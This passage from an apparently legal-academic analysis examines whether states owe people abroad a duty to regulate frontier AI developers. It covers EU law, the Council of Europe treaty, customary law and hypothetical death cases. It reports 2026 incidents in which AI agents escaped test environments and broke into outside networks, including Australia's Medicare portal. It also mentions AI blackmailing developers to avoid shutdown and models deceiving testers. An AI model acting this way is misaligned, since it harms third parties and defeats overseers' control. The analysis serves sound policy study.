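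Harm caused by users is much harder to include. After production, the chain covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. Recital 26 in the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) excludes the customers' end of the chain for services, and most developers sell access to their models as a service. A claimant could reply that releasing an unsafe model was part of the company's own operations, and that the people whom companies must consult include those whose rights their "products, services and operations" could directly affect. But a judge might well refuse to treat users' conduct as part of the company's own operations when lawmakers had left users out of the chain.

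Under the 2026 changes, companies first scan their business for general areas of risk, using only information they can reasonably obtain. They must then look closely at the areas where harm is "most likely to occur and most severe". A company could argue that an engineered pandemic is severe but not among the most likely harms, and so never examine it in depth. By contrast, the International Law Commission's articles on cross-border harm expressly cover activities with a low probability of causing disaster.

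The European Union also dropped a rule that would have made national liability laws apply even when foreign law governed the claim. European courts generally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, so a claim by a family in state C could depend on C's law. If a company is liable under national law for breaching the directive, victims still have a right to full compensation, but not to punitive damages.

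Member states can no longer pass stricter general rules on the main steps of due diligence. They may still regulate "specific products, services or situations", and the preamble mentions emerging risks as a reason to do so. France could probably require special checks on models that might help people make weapons, but not a stricter general process for the whole technology industry. Governments may also narrow their existing laws to match the directive. Germany's cabinet had already approved a bill in September 2025 to abolish companies' reporting duty under the German Act and reserve fines for serious breaches.

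### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) is much more relevant to catastrophic risk. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the system's output is used in the EU.

The strictest duties for general-purpose models concern those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must:

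- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists the risks that providers should always consider, including large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

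The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU uses these powers because a model is sold there, not because its developer is based there. If the company from state A also has customers in state D, D can make safety tests a condition of selling there, even though the company, its computers and its engineers are all elsewhere. Lawyers call this the *effects principle*, under which a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. Using this principle is more controversial than regulating a state's own companies. In a joint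 statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU promised to work to ensure that its due-diligence directive did not unduly restrict transatlantic trade.

People in C may benefit from D's rules, because a developer that makes a model safer for European customers will often sell the same model everywhere else. But people in C have no right to that benefit. The developer could offer them a version without the safeguards, or leave the European market. It could also use a dangerous model only inside its own laboratories, where the Act mostly does not apply because it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Act also requires providers to assess risks at EU level, so it would be hard to include a danger that threatened only Kenya's power grid.

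The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) criticises the EU AI Act for letting European companies export AI systems that the EU bans at home. A law based on a home state's duty to people abroad would start by restricting those exports. The Act is therefore better evidence that governments try to protect their own residents from foreign companies than that they accept a duty to people abroad.

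### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Its 46 member states negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

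The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) lists twenty states and the EU as signatories up to June 2026. They include the United States, Britain and Canada, but not China or the United Arab Emirates. The only ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so at least three members still have to ratify.

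The convention's rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the same rules, as Norway does, and taking "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine does. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights complains that this leaves parties to decide how far to cover private companies, "if at all". That is slightly too harsh, because Article 3(1)(b) obliges every party to address the risks from private companies in some way. But a government could meet that obligation with quite weak measures.

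The EU promised to apply the rules to private companies through the AI Act. Its declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems "in the European Union". When the EU accepted this international obligation, it could have included what European companies do elsewhere, but it limited the promise to its own market.

Article 16(4), the moratorium clause, requires a party only to consider banning uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because the clause refers to uses, it may not cover training, when a dangerous model could already cause a disaster. The convention excludes national defence and exempts most research on systems not yet available for use, but it covers testing that could interfere with people's rights.

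### The draft treaty on business and human rights

In June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights. China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany voted against.

Under the draft treaty of July 2023, parties would have to make companies within their territory or jurisdiction respect human rights and carry out due diligence, including in their cross-border business. This would give the home state's duty the clear treaty basis it now lacks. The draft is not binding, and governments were still negotiating the text at the working group's eleventh session in October 2025.

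Governments' resistance to the treaty suggests they don't think they already have the duty it would set out, since they would have less reason to resist a text that confirmed it. This makes it harder for supporters of an existing duty to argue that the treaty would simply write down what human rights law already requires, as treaties sometimes do. Governments have also accepted a similar duty on bribery. The OECD's 1997 convention requires its parties to make companies liable for bribing foreign officials, and it was finished within a year of the start of formal negotiations.

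### Whether the record amounts to custom

The best-known test for customary law comes from *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a method of dividing the seabed had become custom and therefore bound West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty that contained it. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument. It held that state practice had to be extensive and virtually uniform, and had to include the states that the rule would affect most. The states following the practice also had to believe that the law required it. The court noted that governments follow many ceremonial rules almost without exception, but out of courtesy or tradition.

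Regulation of companies' conduct abroad is growing but patchy. Johnston's worldwide survey covers a dozen or so laws and bills, most of them European. Norway has a due-diligence law, and Switzerland has rules on child labour and minerals from conflict zones. Britain, Australia and Canada have narrower laws on forced labour, and Britain's and Canada's mainly require companies to publish reports. Japan has voluntary guidelines. A South Korean bill lapsed in 2024, and bills in Brazil and Mexico have not become law. The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since the 1930s, but it has no general due-diligence law. A rule about AI developers would affect the United States and China most, and neither has a practice of regulating its companies in this way.

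The evidence that states believe they have a legal duty to regulate companies' conduct abroad is even weaker. The EU adopted its directive under its powers to regulate the internal market. Recital 30 states that effects on that market "justify the application of Union law to third-country companies", which defends a power rather than acknowledging a duty. Recital 16 leaves member states' own human rights responsibilities untouched, so it neither accepts nor denies a duty to people abroad.

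EU lawmakers did refer to an obligation in recital 49 of the 2026 amendments, where they wrote that member states must give victims effective access to justice "as a matter of both international law and Union law". They cited Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees a remedy to people whose rights have been violated. A claimant could argue that these victims include people harmed abroad, since the directive was written largely for them. But a right to go to court after a company breaks a law does not establish that the state had to pass that law. In the same recital, lawmakers also explained why the EU was removing its common liability rule.

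The retreats also suggest that governments do not see such laws as a legal duty. The higher thresholds are weak evidence of this on their own, because due diligence requires only reasonable measures, so a government that believes it has a duty can still cut back a generous law. The stronger evidence is that in May 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, whose countries have the best-known national laws, each called for the EU to scrap the directive entirely. Both treated the matter as one of competitiveness. The amendments cite a report that called the directive "a major source of regulatory burden".

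Customary international law therefore doesn't yet require home states to control their companies abroad, and the recent trend is away from such a rule. A claimant would still need one of the treaty arguments, but these laws can help her make it. If a court accepts that state A owes protection to people in B and C, it must then decide what A could reasonably have done. A could hardly argue that it was impossible to regulate a company's work in other countries when France has done so since 2017. Since the EU can require a foreign developer to test its models, report incidents and guard against theft, A would also struggle to explain why it could not require the same of its own developers.

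## Applying the tests to companies that develop frontier AI

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions) had broken into other organisations' networks. No deaths have been reported, but the incidents gave governments something to investigate. Until then, they had heard mostly predictions about developers losing control of their models.

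### What governments now know

OpenAI caused the best-known incident while measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency. They got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Katanich reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full access to one. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion and told law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its tests.

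The agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at another service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an earlier chance to stop them. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic said in July that its model Claude had escaped the company's tests and entered three organisations' live systems. Meta disclosed similar incidents.

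Governments learned of this quickly. The Australian agency published its notice on 24 July. On 30 July, AI experts told President Trump in a letter released by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that a "new and foreseeable threat" had arisen and that his government had only a limited view of what advanced models could do. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), campaigners warned that the lack of federal oversight endangered "people around the world" as well as Americans. A foreign claimant could use that letter to show that campaigners had warned Congress about the danger to people abroad.

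Some people who build these systems had given broader warnings. More than 1,100 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the United States to lead an international effort to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Skai.gr's *Πάνω από 1.100 στελέχη του κλάδου ζητούν «φρένο» στα πιο ισχυρά μοντέλα* (2026). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes another Anthropic employee who put the chance above 10% within ten years.

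On 23 September, leading developers told the UN Security Council that AI could escape human control and help people make biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. As permanent members of the Council, the United States, Britain and China heard the warning directly.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by more than a hundred experts, contains firmer evidence about weapons. It says that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, has also warned governments that models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. A government therefore cannot safely treat a good test result as proof that a model is harmless.

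Developers may have had their own reasons for issuing warnings. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) connects the warnings with the American midterm elections and the companies' planned stock market listings. A judge could discount the warnings on that basis, but not the break-ins, since Hugging Face itself detected one of them.

The incidents show that agents can leave a test and enter strangers' systems, but not that AI can kill millions of people. A claim about attacks on hospitals or power grids can now start from documented events, and the UN Human Rights Committee already expects states to plan for massive cyberattacks. A claim about pathogens depends on developers' tests, which show that such harm is possible, and a claim about extinction still depends mainly on expert opinion. The woman who sued in Germany over CERN's collider lost because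 she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen, whereas someone who feared that an agent would disable a hospital could now explain most of the steps.

### The Medicare breach

Australia did not know for almost three months that an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, had broken into a government website. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament date the breach to 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reportedly first gave the date as 18 July. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on public health spending, and took public and non-public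 data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". But Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach.

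A human rights claim against the United States over the breach itself would probably fail, because the breach endangered nobody's life and exposed no personal information. The breach is more useful as evidence in a later case, because after September 2026 neither government could call it unforeseeable that a developer's agent might break into a public service in another country.

On 10 November Albanese announced a law that would require frontier developers operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation, keep their models secure throughout development and deployment, and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). The plan also includes compulsory risk assessments (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government accepted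 all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach, and intends to legislate in 2027. These measures resemble the licensing and supervision that the European Court required in *Öneryıldız*. However, they would not cover a developer that does no business in Australia, even though its agent could enter an Australian system.

### Türk's "particular obligation"

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, addressed the incidents in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He said an AI system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". He asked countries with AI industries or a place in the AI supply chain to agree on red lines and arrange independent verification. A spokeswoman said failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions,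 according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

Türk's example, an agent escaping its test environment, would make a poor legal red line because escape depends on how well the developer built that environment as well as on how powerful the model is. The EU's existing bans would not supply a better one, because they forbid certain uses of AI on people and do not limit a system's capabilities, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* points out.

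His open letter of 14 September, which he sent to governments and developers, was more specific. He wrote that the few states "hosting leading frontier AI companies" (their home states, in legal terms) have a "particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they do not. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he identified American and Chinese companies as being at the forefront. He asked home states to:

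- require companies to report serious incidents;
- verify what their AI systems can do;
- make human rights due diligence compulsory;
- align their rules so that countries do not compete by weakening them.

Neither Türk nor the Human Rights Council, where he gave the speech, can create legal obligations for states. The UN General Assembly established his post in 1993 to promote and protect human rights, which includes advising governments and criticising them in public. At a UN meeting on AI governance in July, recorded in the UN's *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, he called international human rights law "a binding legal framework". That is true, but the ICCPR does not bind China, which has not ratified it.

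The phrase "particular obligation" is still defensible for states that have ratified the treaty. The treaty does not give countries with large AI industries a special duty, but what due diligence requires depends on what a government can do. The United States can inspect OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices, while Fiji cannot, so the same standard requires more of the United States. This supports a demanding duty towards people living in the United States, but it does not settle whether people elsewhere hold a right against the American government.

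Türk's requests for incident reports and verification follow closely from existing judgments about dangerous industries, but international red lines would need a new agreement. In 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for such an agreement by the end of 2026. Governments had not agreed to any red lines by the time Türk spoke.

Companies have moved some way towards Türk's position. Two days before the letter, Amodei published an essay calling for third-party evaluation and more coordination between companies and governments, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Türk welcomed the proposal but considered voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had argued earlier that month for standards led by industry and overseen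 by governments. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who writes the rules and who can enforce them.

### What the governments have done

The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government had still not published the framework by 9 September, when campaigners asked it to in a letter released by ARI (2026). A week later, a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026) called for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits, with US states remaining free to go further.

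California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls the incidents "a warning shot". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that American laws and bills generally define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, such as 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach fell far below both thresholds.

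The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would override the three states' rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that if a court struck down the bill's transparency duties, the ban on state rules would survive. The United States would then have removed safeguards without replacing them, soon after receiving several warnings, and would find it much harder to show due diligence.

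The EU requires providers of the most capable models on its market to report serious incidents. But OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The scope of the duty is uncertain, partly because it depends on how "serious incident" is defined. Developers could also argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The European Commission could use its power to demand documents to find out what each company knew, which claimants elsewhere can rarely do.

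Britain has relied mainly on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. In 2024 the government said it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The announcement shows that ministers saw a need for binding rules, which would make it awkward for the government to argue later that voluntary testing was plainly enough.

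China has gone further in regulating what its own public can use. Since 2023, companies offering public AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to a developer that offers no service to the public in mainland China, so they are poorly suited to model weights that a company publishes for anyone in the world to download. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 discusses open models, misuse for weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding.

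### Three cases

All three hypothetical cases begin after people have died, because a claim about a future danger would usually fail on victim status.

In one hypothetical case, an American company tests AI agents in California. The agents escape, enter a Sydney hospital's network and disable it, and several patients die. In a second, a British company's subsidiary trains a model in Abu Dhabi, where criminals steal it from a poorly guarded data centre. They use it to shut down a desalination plant, and people in Dubai die for lack of water. In a third, a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and a group abroad removes the safeguards and uses the model to help make a pathogen that kills hundreds of people in Kenya. In each case, the victims' families blame the company's home state.

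| Test | American agents, deaths in Sydney | British company, deaths in Dubai | Chinese weights, deaths in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The ICCPR binds the United States | The ICCPR and the European Convention bind Britain | The ICCPR does not bind China; the treaties on health and children's rights do |
| Foreseeability | Strong after July 2026, because agents had already entered outside systems | Moderate, because theft is an obvious danger but the families need evidence about this model and data centre | Moderate, and strong only if tests had shown that this model could help make a pathogen |
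| Measures taken | Voluntary federal reviews and some state laws | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | Security assessments for some public services in China |
| Measures missing | Binding federal standards and compulsory independent testing | A rule that parent companies must secure models wherever they train them | A compulsory check before a company publishes dangerous weights |
| Cost and other rights | A small obstacle, because secure testing costs much less than a ban | A small obstacle, though the company might leave Britain | A larger obstacle, because publishing weights is arguably expression and benefits researchers in poorer countries |
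| Jurisdiction over the victims | Yes on the UN Human Rights Committee's reading, no on the American one | No at the European Court; arguable under the ICCPR if London directed the work | Unsettled, though the UN committee on economic and social rights would probably accept a duty |
| Link to the company | Strong, because the company tested the agents at home | Strong if London controlled security, contested if local managers did | Strong for the decision to publish, weak for what the killers did |
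| Forum | Inter-American Commission, or a complaint by Australia | European Court, or English courts for a claim against the company | None for individuals |
| Likely result | A good argument, but no binding finding against the United States | The claim against Britain fails | No body hears the families' claim |
| Weakest step | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction | Treaty |
| Fact that would change the result | The company tested the agents in Canada | The attack killed people in Britain | The developer was French and officials had seen tests showing the danger |

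### Why the Sydney families have the best argument

In the Sydney families' case, the causal link between the developer and the deaths is unusually simple, because no terrorist or other outsider chose to attack the hospital. If a developer's own agents go from its test to a hospital's computers, the harm to the patients is about as direct as harm through software can be.

The date of the deaths would matter a great deal. If the patients had died in early June 2026, the United States could have argued that agents were not known to behave in this way. That argument would be very difficult to make by December, and Public Citizen had specifically warned Congress about the danger to people abroad. The government also could not defend itself by saying it did not know what happened inside the laboratories, because the standard covers what it ought to have known.

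The United States would do better to argue that it had taken reasonable measures. A court would have to count state laws as well as federal ones, because the ICCPR applies to all parts of a federal country. If California had required the company to plan for this danger and the company had lied to its regulator, the United States might well have met the standard. It probably would not have met the standard if no authority had the power to inspect the test environment.

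But the families would have little chance to make these arguments. They cannot take the United States to the UN Human Rights Committee, and the Inter-American Commission could only make recommendations. Australia could complain under Article 41, which both governments have accepted, but that procedure does not lead to a ruling. Australia might also hesitate to use it against its closest military ally.

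If the company had tested the agents in Canada, the families could go to the Committee themselves after trying the Canadian courts. The Committee would then apply its broader reading of jurisdiction, even if Canada disagreed with it.

They could also bring a claim against *Australia*, which owes its residents protection and has accepted individual complaints. Jurisdiction would be easy to prove, but showing that Australia had done too little would be harder. It had closed the portal, ordered a review and announced a law within two months of confirming the Medicare breach. The claim would be much stronger if Australia abandoned the law and another agent then killed someone. Australian prosecutors might instead pursue the company, which a court could punish without deciding whether any government had failed in its duty. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* examines how the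 country's criminal and privacy laws could apply to an AI system that enters a network without human direction.

### Why the Dubai families would lose

The UN Human Rights Committee might accept the Dubai families' argument, but it cannot hear individual complaints against Britain. The families could complain to the European Court instead, but after *Duarte Agostinho* it would almost certainly reject their case because Britain had no control over the people in Dubai, even if directors in London had refused to pay for better locks and monitoring.

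Those decisions would help more in a complaint by another state under the ICCPR, because they would show that part of the dangerous activity took place in Britain, where the government could have regulated it. If local managers had ignored London's instructions, the families would have to rely on the less settled claim that Britain must make parent companies control their subsidiaries.

The Emirates could have inspected the data centre and stopped the training, but neither covenant binds them. If the data centre had been in Kuwait, Bahrain or Qatar, the ICCPR would have bound the host state, which would have been in breach of it. Individuals could not have complained under the ICCPR, however, so the families would have had little more recourse than they had in the Emirates.

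The families might have more success suing the company. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue a British parent company in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The court held that a parent can owe a duty of care if it is sufficiently involved in how the subsidiary manages the relevant activity. The Dubai families would still have to show that the parent was responsible for security and should be held liable for what the thieves did. They would be claiming compensation for negligence, so winning would not establish that Britain had violated anyone's right to life.

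If the criminals had attacked a water plant in Britain instead, the victims would have been on British territory, so Britain could no longer win on jurisdiction. The victims' families could go to the British courts and then to the European Court, and would not have to prove that a future danger threatened them personally. Britain would have to explain why it had not made the parent company protect a model that thieves could use against Britain's own population. The families would have a serious case, although no court has decided one like it. They might still lose if officials had no reason to suspect that the model was dangerous or badly guarded.

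### Why the Kenyan families have nowhere to complain

China has not ratified the ICCPR, so the Kenyan families would have to rely on the right to health, children's right to life or customary international law. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says a home state must take reasonable steps to prevent its companies from violating rights abroad. That supports a duty to check a dangerous model before the company publishes it. But China has not accepted individual complaints under the relevant treaties, so the committee could raise the deaths only when it reviewed China's periodic report.

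The families would also have to prove that China should have acted before the release, because it could not switch off the weights once people had copied them. General warnings would help them somewhat. In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, predicted that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*. But that warning was about hacking, and the families would need evidence about pathogens. Tests showing that this model gave an amateur real help would be far better evidence.

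China could reply that the killers would have used another model. Under the European Court's approach in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a claimant does not have to prove that the missing measure would have prevented the harm, but the measure must have had a real prospect of reducing it. The reply would be strong if several equally capable models were already free to download, and weak if this one was clearly better at the dangerous task.

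A ban on all open models would be difficult to justify. Universities, hospitals and small companies can adapt published weights without paying a foreign developer for access, and Kenya's own researchers may depend on them. A narrower rule would forbid companies to publish a model that failed a test of whether it helps users with weapons, and would preserve most of these benefits. The families should therefore argue that China failed to require this test, without claiming that it had to ban open models.

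UN Security Council Resolution 1540 offers another argument, because it requires China to have laws against non-state actors acquiring biological weapons. It also requires controls on related materials and technology, but it defines these by reference to existing treaties and control lists, which were not written with model weights in mind. Kenya could complain to the Security Council that China had breached the Biological Weapons Convention, but China could veto any action. The resolution and the convention give the families no claim of their own.

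The EU's AI Act might apply to the developer if it also placed the model on the European market. The Act's exemptions for open models do not remove the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission could fine the company or restrict further distribution in the EU, but it could not retrieve the copies that the killers had used. The Act also would not make China answerable to the Kenyan families.

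If a French company had published the weights, the families could complain to the UN Human Rights Committee once they had tried the French courts. France would probably argue that its own failure was too indirect a cause of the deaths because the killers had decided to act. The families' best answer would be that officials allowed the release after seeing test results that identified the danger of this misuse.
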